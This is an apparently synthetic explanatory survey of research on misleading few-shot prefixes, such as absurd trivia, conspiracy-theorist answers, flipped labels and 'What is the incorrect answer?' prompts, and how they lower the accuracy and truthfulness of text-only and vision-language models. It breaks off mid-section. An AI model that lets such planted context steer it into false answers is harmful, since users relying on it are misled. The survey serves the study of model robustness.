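# Misleading few-shot prefixes and false answers in text-only and vision-language models

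## Few-shot prompts and vision-language models

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A user can put a few example questions and answers before the real question to show the model how to answer, and it will usually answer in the same way. When the example answers are wrong, some models answer the next question wrongly too, even if they get it right without the examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with a block of absurd answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A claim from the same year is that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are easier to mislead in this way than text-only models.

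### Predicting the next token

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book by Vo (2026), the probability of a whole text is a product of these single steps:

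p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of human writing. This objective does not measure whether the text is true. If a web page has a joke quiz with eight silly answers in a row, the ninth will almost certainly be silly too, so a model that predicts a correct answer has predicted the page badly. Burns and colleagues based their test on this intuition that false text in the prompt should make further false text more probable.

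Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the intuition into mathematics. They suppose that a hidden "concept" lies behind each training document. Biographies, for example, tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to work out from the first sentences which concept it is dealing with. Now give it a prompt that runs "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Hardly any natural document looks like this, but the shared concept is still recoverable, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. In symbols:

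p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average over concepts, and each concept counts in proportion to how well it fits the prompt.

Suppose, for illustration, that one quiz page in a thousand is a joke quiz, and that a wrong answer is 40 times as likely on a joke page as on an honest one. Before any examples, the odds of a joke quiz are 1 to 999. One wrong answer raises them to about 1 to 25, two to 1.6 to 1, and three to 64 to 1. On this account, a single bad example has little effect because a joke quiz is still unlikely, but a handful has a large effect.

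Real models may not fully match this account. Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised kind of training data, assumed a model that fits those data exactly, and ran their experiments on a small synthetic dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large practical models. Neither work establishes whether a given model has "a list of wrong answers" as one of its concepts.

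Imitation also has a more literal mechanism. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads that work together. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. The other, the induction head, uses those marks to find an earlier place where the current token occurred, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that these heads are responsible for most learning from a prompt in small models built only from attention layers, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported experiments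 on large, widely used models. Simulating the loss of this matching and copying suggested that it is essential to learning from examples. The copying need not be word for word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy whole words and their meanings. Models that had lost the token-copying heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

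Inferring a rule and copying a similar example are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used prompts where the two lead to different answers. The prompts define endings for made-up words (in one, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak), show three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then ask for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six put at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% there, and three fell in between. Model size did not separate the two groups, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

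That difference should matter for wrong answers. When the examples closely resemble the real question, the model can reproduce an error just by copying. When they are about something else, there is no relevant answer to copy, so the model can only go wrong by inferring a more general pattern, such as that answers in this text are false, or by being distracted by the unrelated material before the question.

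### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms for these prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction or question but no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, meaning a worked example with its answer, and a few-shot prompt adds several. GPT-3 was typically given 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so any benefit from the demonstrations comes from reading them in the prompt, which the paper calls "in-context learning". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

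The experiments on misleading examples compare versions of one prompt. Here is an invented case.

| Version | Text before the model's answer |
|---|---|
| No prefix | What is the capital of Kenya? |
| Correct answers | How many legs does a spider have? Eight. Which ocean surrounds Hawaii? The Pacific. What do bees make? Honey. What is the capital of Kenya? |
| Wrong answers | How many legs does a spider have? Three. Which ocean surrounds Hawaii? The Arctic. What do bees make? Cement. What is the capital of Kenya? |

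The version without a prefix measures zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly with no demonstrations. If the model cannot name Nairobi here, a prefix cannot mislead it away from the right answer. The version with wrong answers carries a misleading prefix, a block of demonstrations with deliberately false answers. This prefix also makes the prompt longer, changes its format and brings in spiders and bees, so a drop from zero-shot accuracy may not be due to the falsehoods alone. The version with correct answers, the correct-answer control, has all of those features but no false answers. The accuracy gap, the difference between accuracy after correct demonstrations and accuracy after false ones, therefore isolates the effect of the wrong answers.

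The control is needed because correct demonstrations can also hurt performance. Xie and colleagues found settings in their synthetic data where zero-shot prompts outperformed few-shot ones, as Brown and colleagues had already seen with GPT-3.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write the model's prediction as p(y | u, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), where u is an instruction, each x is an input, each y its label, and the last x is the real question. Only the labels y₁ to yₖ differ between the correct and false versions of the prefix. A false prefix therefore keeps the inputs, the format and the range of possible answers, which still indicate what sort of task the model faces.

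### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo divides the usual design into an image encoder, a language model and a part that joins them. The joining part is often called the connector, and the pretrained language model that the builders start from is called the backbone. Many encoders cut the image into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the patch's content and surroundings. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The connector then converts the vectors into the form the backbone uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the Qwen 2.5 VL models place the converted patches in the language model's context like the embedding (the vector form) of any other token.

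LLaVA is an early and simple vision-language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, a language model that follows instructions well. They connected the two with a single matrix that converts image vectors into vectors of the same size as Vicuna's word embeddings. They first froze the encoder and Vicuna and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Then, in the stage called visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the matrix and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and questions about images with suitable responses. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the responses from captions and the coordinates of boxes drawn around objects, without access to the pictures.

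Newer models keep the same basic design at a larger scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a vision encoder, a connector that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one visual token, and a Qwen3 language model as the backbone. Training updates only the connector for the first 67 billion tokens, then all three parts for about two trillion more, some of them from plain text. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* and find that designs with a separate vision encoder, such as Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4, still dominate among models that read images. In the alternative, which they call early fusion, models such as Chameleon map images and text into one shared space from the start, without a separate encoder.

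A vision-language model processes text with a backbone that began as an ordinary language model, so it probably retains the tendency to continue patterns in a prompt. But the Qwen Team reports that the flagship Qwen3-VL beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, so training has changed how it handles text as well as enabling it to process images. If a vision-language model and its text-only counterpart differ in how easily they are misled, the difference could come from the images or from trillions of tokens of further training.

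### Questions about pictures

The standard test for such models is visual question answering, in which the model is given an image and a question about it and must give a short answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' sample items, the image is a photograph of people loading luggage in an underground car park, the question is what type of vehicle it features, and the answer is a black sport utility vehicle. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and ten million answers.

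Scoring has to allow for different answers that may both be right, such as "gray" and "light gray". *Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures* (2020) describes the rule for VQA v2.0, the dataset's second version, which has answers from ten people for every question. A model's answer scores the number of people who gave it divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, so an answer that only one person gave scores a third.

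A model can also do well on such questions without using the picture, because bananas are usually yellow. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA v2.0 to counter this by matching each question with two similar images that have different answers. The models it tested did significantly worse on this balanced set. *MME* (2023), another benchmark, asks two yes-or-no questions about every image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Guessing gets half of the single questions right but both questions on only a quarter of the images. Scoring by pairs is useful with misleading prompts because a prefix that pushed a model into answering "no" every time would leave it at 50% on single questions but zero on pairs.

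Few-shot prompts can include images as well as text. In the visual question answering experiments in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024), each demonstration consists of an image, a question and an answer, and several demonstrations precede the real image and question. A misleading prefix can therefore be all text or include images. Not every vision-language model can use image demonstrations. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues attribute this ability to training on documents that interleave many images with text, whereas LLaVA's tuning data consisted of conversations about one image at a time.

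### Three kinds of misleading context

Wrongly answered examples are one of several ways to mislead a model, and the others have quite different properties. A prompt might put three false answers about spiders, Hawaii and bees before the question about Kenya. It might instead contain a false statement about the question itself, such as "Mombasa is the capital of Kenya", or the user's opinion, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Mombasa, but what do you think?"

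The wrongly answered examples don't mention Kenya, so a model that errs after them has to come up with its own wrong answer. Examples drawn from the same task are a partial exception, because their wrong labels are also possible answers to the real question. The false statement contains a specific wrong answer, and accepting it can be reasonable, because capitals do change and people often give a model a document so that it will rely on the document over its training. A user's opinion also contains the wrong answer, but gives the model a person to agree with. Training that rewards responses people like may favour this kind of agreement, which researchers call sycophancy.

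Few studies give vision-language models wrongly answered examples, so the evidence has to come indirectly from studies of false statements and user opinions. If a model trusts a false caption over a photograph, we learn that text can outweigh the image, but not that the model would extend a pattern of errors from one question to an unrelated one. The measures also differ. Studies of false statements often report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the misleading text is added. Unless it counts only answers that were initially correct, the flip rate includes changes from wrong to right, whereas an accuracy gap would subtract those changes from the losses.

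### Having an answer and giving another

If a model answers "Nairobi" to the bare question but "Mombasa" after the false examples, the right answer is in its weights and the prompt has kept it out of the output. A model that lacks the answer would say "Mombasa" whatever the prompt. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that, since models often do well zero-shot, a model in a harmful context "knows" the right answer but imitates the context and "says" the wrong one. Here "knows" means that the right answer can be recovered from the model, by another prompt or from its internal activity, and "says" refers to its output.

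When a model answers correctly without the prefix and incorrectly with it, it may still work out "Nairobi" and then override it at a later stage. Or the prefix may disturb the processing so that the model never arrives at "Nairobi". Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes on the way to its output) while the false examples are in the prompt. Burns and colleagues did this with a probe, a small formula applied to the hidden states. They presented each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and searched for a direction in the hidden states along which the two versions come out as opposites, one true and one false. The search uses neither correct labels nor the model's output.

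A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain a distinction between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that distinction. Burns and colleagues note that the method requires the model to be able to judge the truth of the input and to be doing so at that moment, and that it is unclear when those conditions hold.

Images make it harder to tell whether a model that gives a false answer has the correct one. A model has the capital of Kenya in its weights, but it has to extract the colour of a particular bus from the image. If the encoder loses that detail, the backbone lacks the answer whatever the prompt. A correct answer without the prefix may also be a lucky guess based on what buses usually look like, in which case a wrong answer with the prefix is just a different guess.

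## Prefixes of unrelated questions answered wrongly

Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers in front of every test item. According to these answers, people in the United States live for ten years, and the president in 1955 was Abraham Lincoln, who belonged to the Social Democratic Party of Germany. Telescopes work by beams that leave the eye and bounce back into it, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The square root of banana is 42, and there are three "squigs" in a "bonk". The last two answers are more nonsensical than false, since neither question has a true answer.

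Six of the seven questions also appear, with sensible answers, in an OpenAI prompt that *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used by default to test GPT-3. Its answers include Barcelona for the 1992 Olympics and "I have no comment" for the question about the banana. A correct-answer control for the absurd prefix was therefore readily available.

### How the test worked

Most of the test items were unlike trivia questions. They asked whether a film or product review was positive or negative, which of two topics a news article was about, which of two endings suited a story, or whether one sentence followed from another. No answer in the prefix could fit such a question, which rules out copying.

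Burns and colleagues reduced each of ten datasets to a choice between two answers, each correct half the time, so guessing scores 50%. They sampled 1,000 examples per dataset (500 from the smallest) and tested on 40% of them. They averaged over about nine prompt wordings per dataset because accuracy varies a good deal with the wording.

The model's answer is whichever option it scores higher, after a correction called calibration. Models often favour one option whatever the question. To remove this bias, the experimenters count "positive" as the answer only if

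score(positive) > score(negative) + γ

and choose the threshold γ so that each option wins half the time. Suppose a prefix raised the score of "negative" by the same large amount for every review. The uncorrected model would call every review negative and drop to 50%, but γ would absorb the shift and calibrated accuracy would stay where it was. A loss that survives calibration means that the model has become worse at telling good reviews from bad ones.

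These are the calibrated accuracies, averaged over all datasets and wordings:

| Model | No prefix | False prefix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | +1.3 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | −0.8 |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | +3.2 |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | −2.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | −9.5 |
| T0 | 90.5% | 88.2% | −2.3 |

Only UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on question answering, lost much accuracy. Burns and colleagues concluded that most of the models are robust to this kind of prefix. They put the standard error of each average at no more than about 0.8 points, so the standard error of a difference between two averages is roughly 1.1 points if they are independent. UnifiedQA's loss is more than eight times that, while the changes for RoBERTa and DeBERTa could easily be noise. These standard errors cover only the sampling of test items. The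 experiment used a single prefix, and a different set of seven absurd answers might have done more or less damage.

The other five models' robustness is less impressive than it looks. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't continue text in the usual way. The experimenters trained them further to judge whether one passage follows from another and read the answers off those judgements, so there is no obvious reason for a series of silly answers to lead them to give another. Without the prefix, GPT-J and T5 scored only six and nine points above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall. T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets. UnifiedQA, the one model whose score fell, was also the only one that generates text, did well without the prefix and had not trained on most of the datasets (it had trained on one of the ten).

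Even for UnifiedQA, an accuracy of 70.9% is far from consistently false answers. With two options, a model that reversed every answer would go from 80.4% to 19.6%. If the prefix reversed a random share r of the answers, accuracy would be 80.4 − 60.8r, so a drop to 70.9% could mean that the model imitated falsehood on about 16% of the questions. It could also mean that the prefix confused the model, turning a random 31% or so of its answers into coin flips.

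### Falsehood or unfamiliar text

A control experiment by Burns and colleagues undercut the idea that UnifiedQA was imitating the false answers in its prefix. When they replaced the wrong answers with correct ones, the models behaved in much the same way. They therefore suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy because it is "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the text the model usually handles. For example, a block of trivia followed by a film review is unusual whether or not the trivia is right. They describe the results with correct answers as qualitatively similar but published no accuracy figures for them.

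UnifiedQA's 9.5-point loss therefore reflects the whole block of text, not just its wrong answers. A poorly matched prefix can evidently cause a loss of about that size in one model without containing any falsehood, and help another model. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) reports a test in which models drew inferences about adjective-noun combinations such as "artificial intelligence". Five examples in the prompt showed how to use the answer scale, but came from a slightly different task. Three of seven instruction-following models, among them Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2 72B Instruct, scored 6 to 9 points higher without the examples, while the other four scored 3 to 14 points lower.

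Burns and colleagues also looked for signs of imitation by listing the 100 tokens to which UnifiedQA assigned the highest average probability in the answer position on film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" ranked highest, followed by several close variants. With the prefix, both labels stayed in the top 100 but fell in the ranking as tokens unrelated to the review rose. Many of these tokens were numbers, as are several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context.

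The prefix probably did influence the model, but the model may have picked up the form of the answers rather than their falsehood. A number is an odd reply to a question about a film review, and a prefix with true numerical answers could have had the same effect. The check compares the false prefix only with no prefix, so it can't separate these explanations, and it covers one model on one dataset. It also doesn't explain the lost accuracy, because the scoring compares only the two labels, and "42" can take probability from both without changing which is more likely. In free conversation, the model might have replied "42" to a film review, but this scoring can't detect that error.

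### Separating the two effects

A hypothetical model answers 80% of questions correctly with no prefix, 71% after a prefix with correct answers and 70% after one with false answers. An experimenter who ran only the first and last conditions would attribute the whole ten-point drop to the false answers, even though a prefix with correct answers lowers accuracy by nine points.

In general, let Z be zero-shot accuracy, C accuracy after correct demonstrations and F accuracy after false ones. Adding and subtracting C gives

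Z − F = (Z − C) + (C − F)

The first bracket is the prefix effect, the cost of having this sort of text in front of the question. The second is the falsehood effect, which is the same quantity as the accuracy gap. The identity always holds, but either bracket can be negative, and the same total can hide very different situations:

| Invented case | Z | C | F | Total loss | Prefix effect | Falsehood effect |
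|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the prefix | 80 | 71 | 70 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Mostly the falsehood | 80 | 79 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The two cancel | 80 | 86 | 80 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

For UnifiedQA, Z is 80.4 and F is 70.9. If "qualitatively similar" means that C was also close to 71, UnifiedQA belongs in the first row. The models that seemed robust could belong in the third row. GPT-J, for example, gained 3.2 points from the false prefix but might have gained more from a correct one. Without a value for C, it is unclear whether the wrong answers harmed it.

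A small falsehood effect can also hide large changes in which questions the model gets right. The effect is the share of questions it gets right only after the correct prefix, minus the share it gets right only after the false one. A one-point effect could mean that the false prefix lost the model correct answers on 1% of questions and gained it none, or that it lost 8% and gained 7%. Measuring how often wrong answers mislead the model therefore requires comparing its results on each question under both prefixes. This pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because it controls for each question's difficulty. Without pairing, a one-point effect would be indistinguishable from zero if each average had an error of 0.8 points.

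Comparing a prefix of correct answers with a prefix of wrong ones isolates the effect of falsehood only if the prefixes differ in nothing else. Absurd answers are strange as well as false. After a question about the Olympics, "on the moon" is much stranger than "in Madrid", even if both are false. The cleanest comparison uses correct and wrong answers of the same kind and length.

### Asking for the wrong answer

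A follow-up experiment on five of the six models (all but T0) found prompts that did far more damage without using wrongly answered questions. Two added the question "What is the incorrect answer?", one before the original prompt and one after it. A third named the wrong option as one of the choices, without labeling it right or wrong. A fourth did the same with the right option.

Asking for the incorrect answer at the start of the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 85% to 27%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a two-option test, so this model was systematically choosing the wrong option. By the arithmetic used above, it reversed about 83% of its answers. Naming the wrong option beforehand lowered DeBERTa's accuracy to below 31%. GPT-J's accuracy hardly changed, but we can conclude little from this because it started near chance, at 52.4%. Each of the other four models fell below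 50% on at least one prompt and lost more than 25 points.

So these models could give many wrong answers, but the absurd trivia hadn't made them do so. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a model that gives the incorrect answer on request has followed an instruction, even though its answer is scored as wrong for the original question. A prompt that names an option also supplies words the model has to choose between. Naming the right option shifted the models' accuracy as well, so part of the effect comes from mentioning an option at all. The request affected UnifiedQA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa when it came at the end of the prompt, but only UnifiedQA and T5 when it came at the start.

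### Answers from a conspiracy theorist

The "harmful" prompt of Lin and colleagues is closer to the original design. Their benchmark has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. They put three other questions before each one, with answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. The first answer names a triangle of "puppet masters" as the enemies of humanity, the second predicts mass arrests of a satanic elite, and the third recommends crystals, psychics and energy healing for feeling better.

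The largest GPT-3 model answered 28.9% of the questions truthfully with no prefix (Z), 20.4% after OpenAI's correct trivia (C) and 12.5% after the conspiracy theorist prefix (F). The prefix effect (Z − C) is therefore 8.5 points, and the falsehood effect (C − F) is 7.9 points.

The split is unreliable, because of how the questions came about. Lin and colleagues tried out their first questions on GPT-3 with the correct trivia in front, and threw away those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions selected for being hard under exactly the condition that serves here as the control, which pushes C down and makes the prefix look more harmful than it is. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. On those, an average truth score between 0 and 1 comes to 0.315 with no prompt, 0.284 after correct trivia and 0.157 after the conspiracy theorist. In points out of 100, the prefix effect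 is now 3.1 and the falsehood effect 12.7. (On the same scale, the full set gives 6.6 and 8.4.)

The content of the prefix seems to matter much more here than it did for UnifiedQA. The two prompts differ in more than truthfulness, since they contain different questions and the harmful one also has a distinct voice. The harmful prompt's material is also not wholly unrelated to the benchmark, which includes questions about conspiracies and health. But some of the bad answers are about topics further from the prompt. When asked for great investments with no risk at all, GPT-3 recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after the harmful prompt, and replied that it had no comment after a prompt that told it to be careful.

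*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason why the conspiracy theorist had more effect than the moon Olympics. It proposes that a model learns to recognise groups of authors who tend to be right or wrong together, and that it continues a text as a member of the group would. Many writers on the web believe in both healing crystals and secret cabals, but few place the Olympics on the moon and also misjudge film reviews. The paper limits its account to plausible errors and excludes blatant ones.

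Their evidence that untruthfulness spreads between unrelated topics comes from training, not prefixes. They trained Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on false answers to part of Lin and colleagues' benchmark and tested it on the remaining questions. Truthful answers fell from 39.0% to 9.8%. Training on trivia questions with correct answers also lowered the figure, to 24.4%, so a control matters here too. They did try putting correct examples in the prompt without any training. Twenty examples made the model substantially more truthful, but ten did not.

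### Three near misses before a trivia question

The best-controlled test on more recent models is by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They wanted cases in which a model answers a question wrongly although it has the knowledge to answer correctly. They used ChatGPT to help compile 20 trivia questions, each with a wrong answer similar in kind to the right one, such as Berlin for the capital of France or helium for the element with the symbol H. A few of the answers are barely wrong, such as 300,000 kilometres per second for the speed of light. They put three of these pairs, drawn at random, before each test question. The test questions were also general knowledge, so they shared a format with the prefix but seldom a subject.

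Simhi and colleagues counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in all six attempts, each preceded by three correctly answered examples. Accuracy after correct demonstrations is therefore 100% by construction, and every known question the model misses after the wrong examples counts as a loss. Some of those losses would occur after any change to the prompt, because a model that succeeds six times can still fail on the seventh. A milder prompt, which asked for accurate, factual answers and included one example and no errors, gives a rough idea of how many. The table shows the share of known questions that each model then got wrong on two standard question sets.

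| Model | TriviaQA, mild prompt | TriviaQA, three wrong answers | Natural Questions, mild prompt | Natural Questions, three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

Subtracting the mild prompt's effect leaves between 4 and 15 points that plausibly come from the wrong answers. This estimate is rough because the two prompts also differ in their instructions and number of examples. It still differs in direction from the control result in the UnifiedQA experiment, and the experimental designs may explain why. The models here continue text, they do well on the questions without the prefix, and the prefix has the same form as the question that follows, all of which may make them more likely to continue the pattern of wrong answers.

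The published examples of errors fit this reading. After the wrong answers, Gemma named Mary instead of Bathsheba as the mother of Solomon, and Llama named John F. Kennedy instead of Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of united Germany. Both are near misses of the right type, like the answers in the prefix. A few chosen examples can't show that the models picked up on the kind of error. Comparing near misses with absurd answers on the same questions would test this directly.

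### Models of 2025 and 2026

No published test seems to have used a prefix of unrelated, wrongly answered questions on a model released in 2025 or 2026, although a paper on another subject may include such a test. The most similar recent work uses errors more closely related to the question.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B (2024) short statements about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements about other people than after two true ones. The comparison is properly controlled because both prefixes have the same form. But every statement concerns the same kind of fact, so the model might have learned only that the languages in this text are wrong. A lower probability also does not always change the answer.

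*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in long tasks. The experimenters gave models an artificial record of their own earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the lower the models' accuracy at the hundredth step. Larger models were no less susceptible, and the effect appeared even in frontier models running without a reasoning stage. But here the errors came from the task the model was still working on and appeared as its own work, which gives it more reason to continue the pattern than someone else's wrong answers to unrelated questions would.

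## Wrong answers to examples of the same task

When the demonstrations come from the same task as the question, a model can go wrong just by repeating one of their labels. For example, it might call a favorable film review "negative" after seeing eight other favorable reviews labeled that way. The wrong labels may also be informative. If every favorable review is labeled "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive", someone has apparently swapped the labels, and a model that swaps them too has correctly inferred how the prompt assigns them.

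### Permuted, random and half-correct labels

Halawi and colleagues compared correct labels with three kinds of misleading labels. The table shows all four kinds for an invented task, sorting headlines into sport, business and science.

| Headline | Correct | Permuted | Random | Half-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker signs for Milan | sport | business | sport | sport |
| Bank cuts its dividend | business | science | science | science |
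| Probe reaches Saturn | science | sport | sport | science |
| Sprinter breaks record | sport | business | science | business |

Permuted labels follow a fixed rule, here sport → business → science → sport, so every example of a class gets the same wrong label. A model could learn the rule and label a new headline about an airline's profits "science". Random labels are drawn separately for each example, so they follow no rule, and some are right by chance, like the first one here. Half-correct labels are right for half of the examples and permuted for the rest.

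In a two-class task, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct by chance. Random labels are therefore nearly the same as half-correct labels, and both are a much milder change than making every label wrong.

### Two findings about GPT-J

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels did little harm. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually giving each 16 demonstrations. They scored each model in two ways, so they count "12 models". Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

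When every label in the demonstrations was wrong, GPT-J still kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 100% on multiple choice and 92% on classification. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, but it still did significantly better than with no demonstrations.

Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J up to 40 demonstrations from each of 14 classification datasets. With 40 demonstrations, accuracy was 65.5% when the labels were correct and 37.4% when they were permuted, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points with half-correct ones.

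A model could lose that much accuracy by copying the swapped labels or by guessing. To tell these apart, Halawi and colleagues took the nine datasets with more than two classes and counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the permutation assigns to the question. A model that was guessing would spread its errors over all the wrong labels. GPT-J chose the swapped label increasingly often with more demonstrations, and after 40 it did so twice as often as at the start.

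The two papers disagree less than they appear to. The "barely hurts" finding is an average over several models given random labels, while the 0.28 figure comes from permuted labels in one model that both groups found to be sensitive. The gap with permuted labels was only about 12 points for GPT2-XL and 16 for GPT-NeoX. Halawi and colleagues say their result agrees with what Min and colleagues saw in GPT-J.

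That still leaves 10 points against 28 for the same model with every label wrong. The number of demonstrations probably explains part of the difference, since the gap grew with more demonstrations on most of Halawi and colleagues' datasets. Min and colleagues found a small, steady loss at every number they tried, but that test used random labels, and for classification it used MetaICL, not GPT-J.

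The scoring differed too. Halawi and colleagues used the usual "direct" method, which asks how probable each label is after the text. For GPT-J's classification result, Min and colleagues used the "channel" method, which asks how probable the text is after each label:

direct: choose the y with the highest p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

channel: choose the y with the highest p(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

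Under channel scoring the model never has to produce a label, so copying earlier labels can't directly determine its answer. With direct scoring, GPT-J was not significantly better than guessing on many of Min and colleagues' classification datasets, so wrong labels had little room to lower its accuracy. Halawi and colleagues corrected for the model's bias towards particular labels, which may have raised GPT-J's accuracy and left more room for wrong labels to reduce it.

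### What wrongly labelled examples still teach

A model can perform better with wrongly labeled demonstrations than with none, because demonstrations contain more than labels. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the benefit into three parts by comparing a model's replies to the same questions with and without demonstrations.

- **Label space** is the set of permitted answers. "Neutral" falls outside it if the choice is between "positive" and "negative". This part of the benefit is the number of correct answers gained when such replies become valid, minus the number lost when valid replies become invalid, divided by N.
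- **Label format** is the wording. A reply of "none-entailment" means the right kind of thing, but a scoring script that expects "not entailment" may miss it. The calculation is the same as for label space.
- **Discrimination** is the ability to pick the right label. Among replies that are valid both times, it is the number that go from wrong to right minus the number that go from right to wrong, divided by N.

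Long and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on nine classification datasets with five demonstrations. Even when the labels were correct, the demonstrations helped mostly by showing the models which labels were possible and how to format an answer. They did not reliably help the models choose the right label, because they turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. When the experimenters made all the labels wrong, the models became much worse at choosing the right label, but the share of replies that the demonstrations made valid hardly changed.

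Suppose a model scores 50% with no demonstrations and 75% with correct ones, and that 20 of the 25 points come from label space and format and 5 from discrimination. If wrong labels don't affect the 20 points but turn the 5 into −5, the model scores 65%. That is 15 points higher than with no demonstrations, the comparison Min and colleagues emphasised, and 10 points lower than with correct ones, the comparison Halawi and colleagues emphasised. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations excludes any gain they share, so it mostly measures discrimination.

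This account fits the two papers only loosely. Both restricted answers to a fixed list of labels, so demonstrations could not help by preventing invalid replies. Seeing words from the real label set still seems to help, however. With direct scoring, Min and colleagues' models did 5 to 16 points worse when the demonstrations had random English words as labels than when they had random labels from the real set.

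Long and colleagues count only correct answers in their definitions of label space and format, but for wrong labels they report how many replies became valid, whether right or wrong. Wrong labels could have made those newly valid replies less accurate without changing that figure.

### Larger models

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped an increasing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that ignores the flipping should keep its accuracy, one that guesses should score 50%, and one that follows the flipped labels perfectly should score close to zero.

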